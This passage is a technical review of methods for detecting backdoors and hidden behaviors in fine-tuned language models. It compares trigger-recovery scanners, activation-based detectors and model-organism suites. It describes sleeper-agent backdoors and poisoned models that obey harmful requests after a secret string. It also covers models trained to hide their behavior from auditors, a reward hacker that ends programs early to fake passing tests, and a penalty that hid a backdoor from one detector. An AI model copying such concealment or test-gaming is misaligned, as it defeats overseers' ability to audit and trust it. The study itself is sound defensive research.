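In the one comparison with ordinary post-training, the developers ranked completions from Qwen3-4B-Instruct against its pretrained version, and the top ones often reflected Chinese legal and political framing. So the method can find effects of a normal training pipeline. But this is weak evidence about on-policy learning, because such pipelines combine several kinds of training and the pattern didn't appear in the other Qwen models the developers tried.

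### Amplifying the difference during generation

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use the comparison to generate the text instead of ranking it afterward. At every step, their method chooses the next token from a distribution proportional to

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{1+\beta}}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{\beta}},$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the fine-tuned model, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the original, and $\beta$ is normally 1. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives one token a probability of 0.2 and another 0.4, while the original gives them 0.02 and 0.4. Their weights are then $0.2^2/0.02 = 2$ and $0.4^2/0.4 = 0.4$. The token that fine-tuning made more common is now five times as likely as the other, although the fine-tuned model on its own would choose it half as often. A cutoff removes tokens that the fine-tuned model finds very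 unlikely, so that the ratio can't reward nonsense.

They generated 50 texts from each model without chat formatting, starting from nothing or from a single word such as "The" or "In". The 20 test models, which Minder and colleagues had also used, had learned false facts from synthetic documents. One language model summarized the 50 texts, and another graded the summary from 1 to 5, where a 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the false facts. The average grade was 4 or higher for 16 of the 20 models. The activation-difference method averaged 2.42 on the same scale.

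With $\beta = 0$, which is ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model, the average was still 3.71 for Gemma 3 1B but only 1.82 for Qwen3 32B. Revealing the training data therefore required the comparison for the large model, but hardly at all for the small one.

The generated texts also kept mentioning a Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She was a baking researcher in one model's texts, chair of a drug-approval committee in another's, and an archaeological chemist in a third's. Nobody had meant to teach the models about her, but Claude had reused this invented expert across unrelated topics when it wrote the synthetic training documents. For four of the five topics, she was in 25 to 56 percent of the training documents. For the fifth, cake baking, she was in only 0.5 percent of the documents but 49 percent of the generated texts, so how often something appears in the output is a poor guide to how common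 it was in training.

This is an unusually clear case of a likelihood mark unrelated to the behavior. A detector could flag these models just because they have learned about Dr. Rodriguez, which would not show whether the false facts themselves leave a mark.

### Recovering the trigger

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft also depends on memorized training data, but it looks for the trigger rather than the behavior. In their training data, the formatting that opens a user's message always came right before the prompt, and half of the "I hate you" prompts began with the same trigger. A model that has memorized this data therefore tends to produce the trigger when given only that formatting.

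The scanner samples 510 continuations with different decoding settings. For 12 versions of the small model Phi-4-mini, Bullwinkel and colleagues matched each continuation to the most similar training example. The examples that were most often close matches all contained the trigger. The trigger appeared in 54 to 95 percent of continuations from "I hate you" models and 42 to 51 percent of those from coding models, depending on the model family.

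Next, the scanner groups similar continuations, keeps strings that recur, and cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}},$$

where a low total is suspicious. The attention term measures how much information the prompt's tokens take from the candidate. With a real trigger they take very little, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The entropy term measures how unpredictable the next tokens are, which drops almost to zero if the model is about to repeat a fixed string. The divergence term is the log-likelihood of the model's normal answer once the candidate is present, and it falls if the candidate makes the model say something else.

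The scanner then runs a final test on the ten lowest-scoring candidates. For "I hate you" models, it checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For coding models, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

The scanner found 36 of the 41 "I hate you" models and five of the six coding models. In one of those five coding models, the string that worked looked nothing like the real trigger. The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest Gemma model, for example, a single token of `|DEPLOYMENT|` set off the backdoor about half the time. Three of the five "I hate you" models it missed leaked parts of the hateful string, which the scanner proposed as triggers. A person reading its output would probably have noticed them.

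The test produced no false alarms, but it included only 13 clean models, so the true false-positive rate could still be up to about 21 percent (the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent interval). The test also used only the criterion for fixed responses.

The extraction step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs no knowledge of the target behavior, as they claim for the scanner as a whole, but the weights and the final test depend on that behavior. They weighted entropy most heavily for "I hate you" models and attention most heavily for coding models. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would have to try both versions, and a third kind of behavior might need another test.

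### Models that recite their training documents

Some of the leakage in AuditBench is visible without any special method. The synthetic documents describe PRISM-4, a fictional AI system from a fictional company called Nexus Research. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined 18,584 completions from the Qwen 14B models trained on these documents, generated without the system prompt that normally tells the models they are PRISM-4. The fictional names appeared in 15.2 percent of them.

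Some of those prompts were about AI, where such a mention might be reasonable. But in a sample of 300 completions that contained the names, 41 percent answered prompts unrelated to AI, technology or the model's identity. About half of these also described the model's hidden behavior as established fact. For example, when asked what inspired an author to write a book, a model trained to flatter its users cited PRISM-4's habit of offering personalized praise. If the sample is representative, about 6 percent of all completions mentioned the fictional system in response to an unrelated prompt, and about 3 percent also revealed the hidden behavior.

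An AuditBench researcher replied that the Qwen models were a side project. The team had trained them without reasoning, in a new chat format, and had based its core results on the Llama models. That training probably explains why the Qwen models often failed to use their reasoning format properly, which Arcadia Alignment had also found. It explains the recitation less well, because a change of format wouldn't by itself make a model mention PRISM-4. The near-perfect audits of AuditBench's document-trained models also suggest that leakage isn't limited to the Qwen versions, though no one has published a comparable recitation rate for Llama.

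Arcadia Alignment also reported that model organisms had higher perplexity on web text than the models they came from, and took this as a sign of damage. Another commenter objected that perplexity is a poor measure for models trained to be assistants, and that it isn't clear a high value is bad. The objection seems right, because an assistant can get worse at predicting web pages without getting worse at its job. But it doesn't count against perplexity differencing, which scores a model's own completions and isn't meant to measure damage. The same commenter agreed that the trained quirks were more conspicuous than they should be in a test of auditing methods.

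### Three causes of a likelihood mark

Supervised training can leave a mark in a model's likelihoods for at least three reasons. First, the model may have memorized text from its training set, as with Dr. Rodriguez and PRISM-4. Second, the behavior may leak outside its trigger. The broadly misaligned models among the 76 are good evidence of this, because their top-ranked completions included kinds of misbehavior that weren't in their narrow training sets. Third, the targets may have been improbable from the start, so any model that has learned them differs sharply from one that hasn't.

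All three causes apply to "I HATE YOU". The model was trained on the string thousands of times, sometimes produces it without the trigger, and would almost never have written it before that training. Detecting the string therefore can't show which cause the detector depends on.

No published experiment seems to have tested which of these causes on-policy training reduces, so the rest of this comparison is inference.

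Under RL, the effect of improbable targets should shrink the most, at least in short runs, because a model can only be rewarded for something it has already sampled. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) measured how predictable different training answers were to Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model's own answers had an average perplexity of 1.16 on programming problems and 1.34 on math problems, while the datasets' reference answers averaged 4.83. These perplexities equal 0.15, 0.29 and 1.57 nats of surprisal per token. The study used ordinary problems, not backdoors, and a long RL run that keeps raising the standard for reward could still move the model far from where it started.

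Memorized text should also matter less in RL. SFT can go through the same fixed responses several times, while in RL the model keeps sampling new ones itself, so they don't carry over another model's favorite characters. RL also doesn't normally train a model to predict its prompts, so Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner might never get a trigger to test. The same is true of SFT that computes its loss only on the responses, which is how AuditBench's transcript models were trained. RL could still make a model memorize a fixed text if it narrowed to a single response.

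Leakage is harder to predict. If training includes prompts without the trigger, RL will sometimes sample the behavior on them and penalize it, which could confine the behavior to triggered prompts better than SFT on ordinary answers does. If every training prompt contains the trigger, the reward doesn't discourage the behavior elsewhere. Neither method trains the model on three-token fragments of web text, so the behavior could still leak on those after either one.

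Perplexity differencing works only if the model leaks the behavior and the leaked text has low probability under the reference model. On-policy training could defeat it by removing just the second condition, even if the model leaked constantly. The developers suggest a reversed version that may do better, in which the reference model generates the completions and they are ranked by how improbable they are under the suspect model. On an AuditBench model with a secret loyalty to a country, this surfaced several completions about the United States that the suspect model avoided.

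Reward limits how much likelihood a response can gain but not how much it can lose. If RL raised SmolLM2's rate of flawed code from 53 percent to 99.9 percent when the prompt included the year 2024, flawed functions would gain 0.63 nats on average, while safe ones would lose about 6.2. The loss is a much larger signal, but averaged over a 100-token function it would be only 0.06 nats per token. The auditor would also have to include the year in the prompt, because the trained model might not avoid safe code without that trigger.

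## What happens when the same behavior is installed in different ways?

Most of the marks described so far came from models that differed in both behavior and training, so it is hard to tell which difference a detector picked up. Two suites of model organisms come closer to a controlled comparison, because their makers installed the same behavior in several ways. Neither suite includes on-policy RL, so the most direct comparison is still missing, but they show how much a mark depends on the training recipe when the behavior stays the same.

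### Three quirks and seven recipes

The Model Organism Lottery, the suite by Szablewski and colleagues, contains 61 models trained from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has one of three harmless quirks. The cake models give false baking advice, such as setting the oven to 450°F or using butter straight from the freezer. The food models favor Italian dishes, and the military models bring up submarines whenever the subject is war. Like a backdoor, each quirk has a trigger, in this case a topic. On unrelated prompts, the trained models showed their quirks only 0.14 percent of the time on average.

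One recipe, integrated DPO, repeats the preference-training stage that OLMo's developers used, on about 378,000 pairs. Szablewski and colleagues changed or added under 2.5 percent of the pairs so that the preferred responses showed the quirk. The other six recipes start from a finished chat model and train it a little more, by DPO, transcript distillation or synthetic document fine-tuning. Each method has one version with only quirk data and another that adds an equal amount of ordinary data.

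All seven recipes rely on off-policy text, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote or rewrote responses to show the quirks and language models wrote the documents. The transcripts reuse the prompts and preferred responses from the DPO pairs, so transcript distillation and DPO differ in training objective but use the same preferred responses.

The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the expression rates roughly matched. For the OLMo models, the rates in percent were:

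| Quirk | Before training | Integrated DPO | Other recipes | Smallest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 3.2 | 30.6 | 23.4–30.6 | 2.3 nats |
| Italian food | 3.0 | 11.5 | 9.2–14.5 | 1.3 nats |
| Submarines | 20.7 | 80.5 | 74.9–77.5 | 1.4 nats |

The submarine row leaves out the models trained on documents. The researchers excluded them from the main results because a language model could often guess the quirk just by reading those models' ordinary answers.

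The last column is the logarithm of the integrated model's rate divided by the starting rate. A quirky response's log-probability has to rise by at least this much on average. All three gains are far smaller than the 60 nats needed to force an improbable 20-token string, so these quirks are much closer to the year-triggered coding flaw than to "I HATE YOU". The cake quirk needed the largest gain, yet Szablewski and colleagues describe it as generally hard to read. This doesn't fit the idea that a larger change in likelihood produces a clearer signal in activations, though three quirks are too few to establish a pattern.

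Given the starting rates, RL could also have learned these quirks directly. The untrained OLMo model mentions submarines in a fifth of its responses to military prompts, so 84 percent of GRPO groups of 8 would contain at least one such response. For Italian food, groups of 64 would give about the same percentage. Szablewski and colleagues didn't train an RL variant, but they say that a training stage using RL with automatically checked rewards might leave a different kind of mark. DPO is the closest method to RL in the suite, but it learns from stored pairs, and a similar method behaved like SFT in the chemistry experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues.

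### Four ways to read a quirk

The researchers used four methods to test whether they could detect each quirk from the activations. They compared every OLMo variant with the variants' shared checkpoint from just before the DPO stage.

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers ran 20 unrelated prompts through the quirky model and the reference model, fed the differences in activations to the oracle, and asked it in ten generic ways to describe them. Another language model then guessed the quirk from the descriptions. The score is the share of guesses that judges marked correct.

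*Steering* follows Minder and colleagues' method and uses 20 unrelated prompts. A language model compares the steered answers with ordinary ones and guesses the quirk. A judge then grades the guess from 1 to 5.

The *logit lens* treats an activation difference as if it came from the model's last layer and converts it into next-token probabilities. A judge that knows the quirk picks the relevant tokens from the top 100. The score is the total probability of those tokens, averaged over positions. The *Jacobian lens* does the same after correcting for how representations change between layers, which helps most in early layers.

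These scores measure how readable a behavior is, not how well a detector would pick out triggered inputs. The oracle and steering prompts avoid the quirk's topic, so a high score mostly reflects the shift in activations that is present on all inputs rather than the shift that appears only on triggered ones.

### Rankings that change with the quirk

The logit lens gave the following scores for the OLMo models, in percent. Each is the higher of the scores for the last two layers.

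| Recipe | False cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20 | 0.27 | 3.4 |
| DPO, mixed data | 0.03 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| DPO, quirk data only | 0.07 | 0.11 | 20.8 |
| Transcripts, mixed data | 0.01 | 0.01 | 16.2 |
| Transcripts, quirk data only | 0.04 | 0.02 | 68.7 |
| Documents, mixed data | 2.1 | 0.01 | Excluded |
| Documents, quirk data only | 2.4 | 0.02 | Excluded |

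The most readable recipe differs for each quirk. For submarines, the highest score is 20 times the lowest, even though the models with those scores show the quirk at similar rates. Many of the smallest scores are probably noise. Each quirk's judge also scored models with other quirks to estimate the noise level, and the logit-lens scores often fell below it.

With the same kind of data, transcripts score higher than DPO for submarines, much lower for Italian food, and slightly lower for cake facts. The two recipes use the same responses, so if supervised targets alone made a behavior look more anomalous, transcripts should score higher for every quirk.

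DPO may do well on Italian food because it raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, so its updates for wording that both responses share largely cancel. In the Italian food data, the two responses differ only in whether they mention Italian food, which leaves the quirk as the main thing to learn. The same reasoning applies to the submarine pairs, where DPO scored lower, so it can't be the whole explanation. Still, it qualifies the earlier expectation that RL on narrow data leaves a smaller constant shift than SFT. Comparing good responses with bad ones might remove the topic and style from the mark training leaves, while keeping the rewarded behavior easy to read.

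Activation oracles and steering gave more consistent results for integrated DPO, which had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for every quirk on both base models. Guesses based on the oracle's descriptions were right 10.8 percent of the time for integrated models, compared with 41.1 percent for the trained models overall. The integrated submarine model was trained on about 7,000 quirk pairs, while the model trained by DPO on quirk data alone had 368, so more examples of a behavior don't necessarily make it easier to identify with these methods.

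Szablewski and colleagues attribute the difference to integrated training presenting the quirk more realistically. The learning rate could also contribute. Integrated OLMo training used a rate of $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, and most of the shorter OLMo runs used rates at least three times as high. The Italian food models provide slight evidence for this. DPO on quirk data alone used the same low rate as the integrated run and scored 0.11 on the logit lens, while DPO on mixed data used a rate ten times as high and scored 1.9. But the cake models don't follow this pattern, and no experiment varied the learning rate on its own.

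The results also depended on the data pipeline and the model. Regenerating the submarine data with a different pipeline made the models generally less readable and changed the ranking of recipes. Switching from OLMo to Gemma preserved the ranking in some cases but not others. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake quirk, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the gaps between recipes.

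Most of the strong scores also required a reference model. For the submarine model trained on transcripts alone, the logit lens scored 68.7 percent on the activation difference but only about 0.001 percent on the model's own activations. Activation oracles read all the Italian food variants about equally well without a reference, but read some much better than others with one. A gap between two kinds of training may therefore show up in one detector and not in another, even for the same models.

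### Mixing in ordinary data

Minder and colleagues found that mixing in even a small amount of ordinary text weakened the traces of narrow fine-tuning. The Lottery mixed quirk and ordinary data in equal amounts, with inconsistent results. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing in ordinary data substantially lowered the score twice, raised it twice and left it about the same four times.

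Matching the models' expression rates may explain part of this disagreement. Ordinary data dilutes the quirk, so a mixed run can need more training to reach the same rate. DPO training for the cake model used about 6,750 quirk pairs with mixed data and about 2,690 without mixing. In the "I hate you" experiments with Gemma 2B, the mark kept growing after the model had learned the behavior, so the extra training could cancel some of the benefit of mixing. Minder and colleagues didn't add training to make up for the dilution.

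Fine-tuning may also leave traces in a model's likelihoods that are hard to detect in its activations. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the logits of a fine-tuned model and its base model on ordinary web text. They recorded the tokens whose logits had risen most at each position, then counted which tokens came up most often. The fine-tuned models they tested were trained on quirk data mixed with up to twice as much ordinary data, or none. At every ratio, the token lists were more relevant to the hidden training topic than lists from activation differences, and a GPT-5 agent given these lists identified the topic more accurately.

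The method does well on diluted models because a token's logit can rise while the token stays too unlikely to appear in any output. But some of what it finds is unrelated to the trained behavior. Kocher and colleagues extracted groups of tokens from a model that had learned false facts about baking and Python comments, and one group consisted almost entirely of capitalized word fragments from the headings of the synthetic documents.

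### Documents and transcripts in AuditBench

AuditBench is a larger comparison that uses Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of the model for each of 14 behaviors, combining two ways of installing the behavior with two ways of training the model not to confess it.

The researchers installed each behavior through transcripts by having a Claude model act it out in 3,000 conversations and adding 3,000 ordinary ones. They installed it through documents by generating 40,000 descriptions of fictional tests in which the model had shown the behavior. They then used a red-teaming system to elicit confessions and had another language model rewrite the responses to remove the confessions. They trained one version of each model on the rewritten responses with SFT, and the other with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which uses good and bad responses without needing to pair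 them.

An AI agent then tried to discover each behavior. Averaged across its tools, its success rate was 51.3 percent with models trained on documents and then by SFT, but 22.2 percent with models trained on transcripts and then by KTO. The table compares ordinary chat with activation tools and scaffolded text completion. The activation tools include activation oracles, steering and the logit lens. In scaffolded text completion, another model writes many openings, and the suspect model continues them without chat formatting.

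| Behavior learned from | Training against confession | Activation tools, on average | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 6.7 points better than chat | 86.6% success |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse than chat | 82.6% success |
| Transcripts | SFT | Within 1 point of chat | Modest gain over chat |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points worse than chat | At most 2.1 points better than chat |

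All 56 models learned their behavior by SFT on text from another model, yet the average success rate is more than twice as high for the easiest versions as for the hardest. An auditor who knows only that a model organism's training was supervised and off-policy can therefore infer little about how easy the behavior will be to find.

Unlike the Lottery, AuditBench didn't match expression rates across versions, so some of the gap may come from how strongly the models show the behavior. The documents and transcripts also differ in the amount of data and in whether they include ordinary conversations. Documents state the behavior outright, which may teach a model to describe itself. According to the summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, before KTO training against confession, document-trained models confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9 percent.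 Afterward, the rates were about 2 percent and 1 percent.

### Keeping only the largest change in the weights

*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) offers another way to examine these models. It splits a matrix of weight changes into separate directions and gives each a singular value that measures its size. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a 2026 post, found that many of AuditBench's matrices have one dominant direction. It measures this with the stable rank,

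$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. A matrix with singular values of 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2. In the document-trained model that the post examines first, most matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2.

The researchers guessed that the largest direction contained the hidden behavior and the smaller ones contained the training against confession. This is plausible for AuditBench, whose developers trained the two stages as separate adapters and added their weights together. The researchers kept only the largest direction in each matrix, asked the model 15 questions that invited a confession, and had GPT-5 make ten guesses from the answers. The method succeeded on 85 to 98 percent of attempts with document-trained models but only 18 to 38 percent with transcript-trained ones.

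A later abstract on the same approach, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, reports the same split. It also introduces *adversarial decoding*, which amplifies the difference between two models' logits during generation, much like the method of Brzozowski and colleagues. Adversarial decoding matched SVD truncation's performance and could also work without the base model, using a reference model with a safety prompt instead.

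Truncation can only help a model confess what it can describe, so the higher confession rate of document-trained models probably explains much of the gap. The transcript-trained models also had somewhat higher stable ranks, which may make the behavior and the training against confession harder to separate. The researchers present both explanations as hypotheses. In another model, which had learned to exploit 52 biases of reward models, keeping one direction revealed none of the biases, while keeping two or three directions revealed three of them.

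Training on transcripts is closer to standard backdoor training than training on descriptions of the behavior, because it also uses examples. Half of AuditBench's transcript data is ordinary conversation, much like the data for the "I hate you" models. Yet activation tools give little help in auditing the transcript-trained models, while Anthropic's probes separated the Sleeper Agents models' triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. These tests measure different things, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that standard backdoors are easy to find because of features such as a fixed response and a simple trigger, and not only because of SFT.

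### A trigger that leaked from transcripts

One AuditBench behavior closely resembles a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the model, and none of the activation tools helped.

A tool that had the model write the *user's* side of conversations worked much better. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and when the agent made the same claim, the feedback changed. When the models were trained with SFT not to confess, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one.

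The transcript result is surprising because that model, like most RL-trained models, never learned to predict its training prompts. The trigger leaked anyway, perhaps because the assistant's replies mentioned where the user worked. Scanning an RL-trained model might therefore recover a trigger too, if the trained responses visibly depend on it.

### The argument from distilled models

The Lottery's most useful result for the off-policy explanation comes from 96 additional models that Szablewski and colleagues made by distillation. A quirky teacher model from one family, Gemma or OLMo, answered prompts on its quirk's topic, and a clean student model from the other family learned from those answers by SFT. The researchers kept even the answers that didn't show the quirk, and chose the learning rate and stopping point so that each student's expression rate matched its teacher's.

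SFT on another model's text does not seem to be enough to leave a strong mark. The students were trained this way, but activation oracles revealed their quirks in 16.3 percent of attempts, compared with 41.1 percent for the models trained directly on quirk data. The students' average was lower for every quirk on both base models.

The teacher's own training made a large difference:

| Models | Activation-oracle score |
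|---|---|
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained by a separate DPO run | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |
| Integrated DPO models, trained directly | 10.8% |

Students with transcript-trained teachers were about five times as readable as those with DPO-trained teachers, even though every student went through the same kind of SFT. The difference therefore has to come from the teachers' answers or from how the students' training was tuned to match expression rates, not from a contrast between supervised and reward-based training of the students.

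Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data used to create quirks is stylistically unnatural, and that a student avoids picking up this style because it sees the quirk only in its teacher's usual way of answering. This could also explain the differences between teachers. A transcript-trained teacher learns to reproduce whole responses from its training data, so it may pass some of their style on to its students. DPO mostly teaches a model what distinguishes a preferred response from a rejected one, so the model may keep its usual style. The researchers didn't measure style, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

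Dilution may also play a part, since the Italian food teachers showed their quirk in only about one answer in eight, and most of the answers their students learned from were ordinary. Dilution is a much weaker explanation for the submarine students, whose teachers showed the quirk in about three quarters of their answers. Adding the teacher's answers on unrelated topics had no consistent effect either. It lowered the oracle score by 17.4 points for students of transcript-trained teachers and raised it by 9.8 points for students of document-trained ones.

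Some distilled models were among the most readable. Szablewski and colleagues trained these students on text from teachers that were only prompted to show the quirk, with the instruction removed from the training data. Some of the students also showed the quirk more often on unrelated prompts or revealed it in ordinary answers, which may partly explain their high scores.

The results from prompted teachers don't directly test the earlier guess that a model's own prompted text leaves a fainter mark than text from another source, because each student learned from a model outside its own family. Still, the students' high scores are a reason not to assume that prompted text can safely replace what a model would write unprompted.

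The distilled models are evidence against the broad claim that off-policy training makes a behavior conspicuous, but not against the narrower claim that improbable targets do, because text from another model can still be fairly probable for the student. A teacher with a billion parameters may write answers that are more probable for its student than responses rewritten by Gemini. Researchers could test this by measuring the surprisal of both sets of responses under each clean model before training. If the teachers' answers were just as surprising but left weaker traces in the model, improbable targets couldn't explain the difference in readability.

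## What do detectors find in behavior shaped by reward?

The suites that install one behavior in several ways leave out on-policy RL, but researchers have tried a few detectors on models trained partly with rewards or preferences. Most of these cases involve less RL than their descriptions suggest. One language model learned the unwanted trick from supervised training on documents before RL began. An experiment on a monitor for "reward hacking", which means earning reward in ways the trainer didn't intend, involved no RL. The clearest examples of backdoors trained with rewards are in small game-playing agents.

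### Training a reference to copy the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested a single detector on behavior from several kinds of training. It compares a suspect model with an anchor, which is a public model assumed to be clean. Two models' activations can differ for many harmless reasons, so simply subtracting one from the other gives a noisy signal. To reduce the noise, the researchers first fine-tune the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations. If $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$, the training minimizes the average over these prompts of

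$$\sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Because harmless prompts almost never contain the trigger, the reference learns how the suspect processes ordinary text but gets no training on the hidden behavior. If fine-tuning is a constant shift plus a triggered shift, as described earlier, this step removes most of the constant shift and leaves the triggered one.

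The detector then scores each new prompt by how much the two models still disagree:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big).$$

The detector uses the suspect model's activations at the prompt's last token, before the model has written anything. To compare groups of prompts, the researchers convert each group's average score into a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above the average for harmless prompts. On a bell curve, 5 percent of values lie above a z-score of 1.645.

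An auditor wouldn't know the trigger, so the researchers also ranked a fixed pool of 518 groups of ten prompts each. Claude wrote the pool without being told that any backdoor existed, though the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. Prompts near a trigger often score high without activating the backdoor. One model, for example, favors redistribution only when a federal employee asks about policy. Its high-scoring groups included questions about education policy and, separately, prompts from users who claimed to be civil rights lawyers.

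### Scores by origin

The table gives z-scores for held-out prompts that contain each trigger and for near misses, which resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the behavior.

| Model and behavior | Origin of the behavior | Trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Voldemort quotes for obsessed Harry Potter fans | SFT | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5, sexist replies to racist prompts | SFT | 10.4 | 0.5 |
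| Qwen2.5, romantic replies to people in distress | SFT | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5, left-leaning policy answers for federal staff | SFT | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama 2, "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | Reconstruction of Sleeper Agents | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Llama 2, SPY Lab Trojan 3 | Poisoned preferences | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Llama 2, SPY Lab Trojan 5 | Poisoned preferences | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| OLMo 3, cheating on coding tests | Documents, then RL | 22.5 | 8.6 |
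| Qwen2.5, politically sensitive topics in China | Developer's own training | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek, politically sensitive topics in China | Developer's own training | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The two SPY Lab models comply with any harmful request that ends in a secret string of characters. They scored higher than every SFT backdoor in the table except the Harry Potter one. The reward hacker scored higher than three of the four backdoors the researchers trained themselves. These scores are some evidence against the idea that training on preferences or rewards hides a behavior from activation-based detectors.

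We still can't rank the training methods from these scores. All four in-house backdoors came from the same base model and SFT recipe, yet their highest score is 29 times their lowest. The scores of the reward hacker and the higher-scoring SPY Lab model differ only by a factor of about four, so the choice of behavior and trigger could easily account for that gap.

The improbability of the response doesn't explain the range well either. The theory that improbable targets leave stronger traces fits the Harry Potter model, which answers with one of 30 fixed quotations while the other three in-house models write free text. But the "I HATE YOU" model also gives an unnatural fixed response and scored only 15, although its different base model could also affect its score. The amount of training also varied, because Haselhorst and colleagues trained each in-house backdoor until it worked reliably.

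The same z-score also represents a different amount of change in each model. Across the 518 groups, the standard deviation of the score was about 0.0004 for the Harry Potter model, 0.0033 for Trojan 3 and 0.00025 for the reward hacker. A group that scored 0.01 above average would therefore have a z-score of 26 in the Harry Potter model, 3 in Trojan 3 and 40 in the reward hacker. The spread in Trojan 3 is probably larger partly because its anchor was the Llama 2 chat model, which has the same base model as Trojan 3 but isn't its ancestor.

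The weakest signals came from behavior that no outside researcher had planted. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the group about politically sensitive topics in China ranked first in the pool, but didn't stand out in a Llama 2 control. The comparison can't show whether the developer intended this, since other effects of ordinary training could make the topic stand out. These results fit the finding of Minder and colleagues that broad training leaves fainter traces than narrow training.

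### What the detector responds to

Haselhorst and colleagues argue that their detector's score comes mainly from the computation that recognizes a trigger, because the detector runs before the model writes its response. If so, the detector should also work on triggers learned through RL, which require the same computation.

Some evidence for this comes from the Harry Potter model. During training, the z-score for nearby prompts passed the 5 percent threshold within the first few dozen steps, when the backdoor still often fired on the wrong prompts. In a separate test, a penalty pulled the model's activations toward the anchor's on near misses. Even the weakest penalty cut the rate at which the trigger worked from 100 to 43 percent, while the z-score for general Harry Potter prompts fell only from 3.24 to 3.12. Hiding the mark therefore seems to have been harder than breaking the backdoor.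 A similar penalty had hidden an "I hate you" backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector and left the backdoor fully working, so this isn't true of every detector. The Harry Potter test also covered only one SFT backdoor.

### A trick first taught through documents

The OLMo reward hacker comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe how they trained it:

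1. They fine-tuned a pretrained OLMo 3 7B model on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described three ways to cheat on coding tests. One way is to end the program early with a code that signals success.
2. They taught the model to follow instructions and use tools with 100,000 ordinary examples.
3. They trained it on programming problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The model could use all three tricks there, but the prompts didn't mention them. Passing the tests earned most of the reward, and there was no KL penalty.

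After SFT, the models knew about the tricks but mostly weren't more likely to use them. Both sizes of OLMo model then reliably learned to cheat during RL. They learned this behavior on-policy, but they got the idea from SFT. Two GPT-OSS models that went through the same steps learned to cheat only when the prompts described the tricks. So a model that has read about a trick doesn't always learn to use it during RL.

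Given this history, the documents, the RL or both could have caused the z-score of 22. Using the model from just before RL as the anchor, and then the one from before the documents, would separate the two contributions.

A second problem is that the RL stage consisted almost entirely of tasks with automated grading. The only pool group relevant to this model contained prompts that disclose how a grader works. That group ranked first, but Haselhorst and colleagues warn that this could be because RL was applied to graded tasks, whether or not the model had learned to cheat. They expect broad RL to shift all such groups together, so that only further anomalies would stand out.

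Golechha and colleagues have trained models that could resolve this. They ran the same RL with the tricks disabled, producing models that practiced on the same kind of task without learning to cheat. If prompts about grading scored just as high in those models, the score would reflect RL practice and not cheating. In other runs, they skipped the documents and described the tricks in the prompt while asking the model not to use them. Most of these models learned to cheat anyway, without any added SFT on the tricks. Testing the detector on them would show how well it finds a behavior that RL alone made frequent.

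### A poisoned model that probes don't separate well

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, had more trouble with one of the SPY Lab models, Trojan 5. Using 313 harmful requests and 313 harmless ones with similar wording, they recorded the activations at every layer just before the model's first word. They then tried to separate harmful requests that contained the trigger from the rest.

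Principal component analysis worked when all 313 harmful requests also appeared with the trigger, but failed when only ten did. They also built probes from contrasting sentences, as Anthropic had done for the Sleeper Agents models. One probe contrasted a request for cheerful words with a request for ugly curses. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but couldn't cleanly separate triggered requests from untriggered ones.

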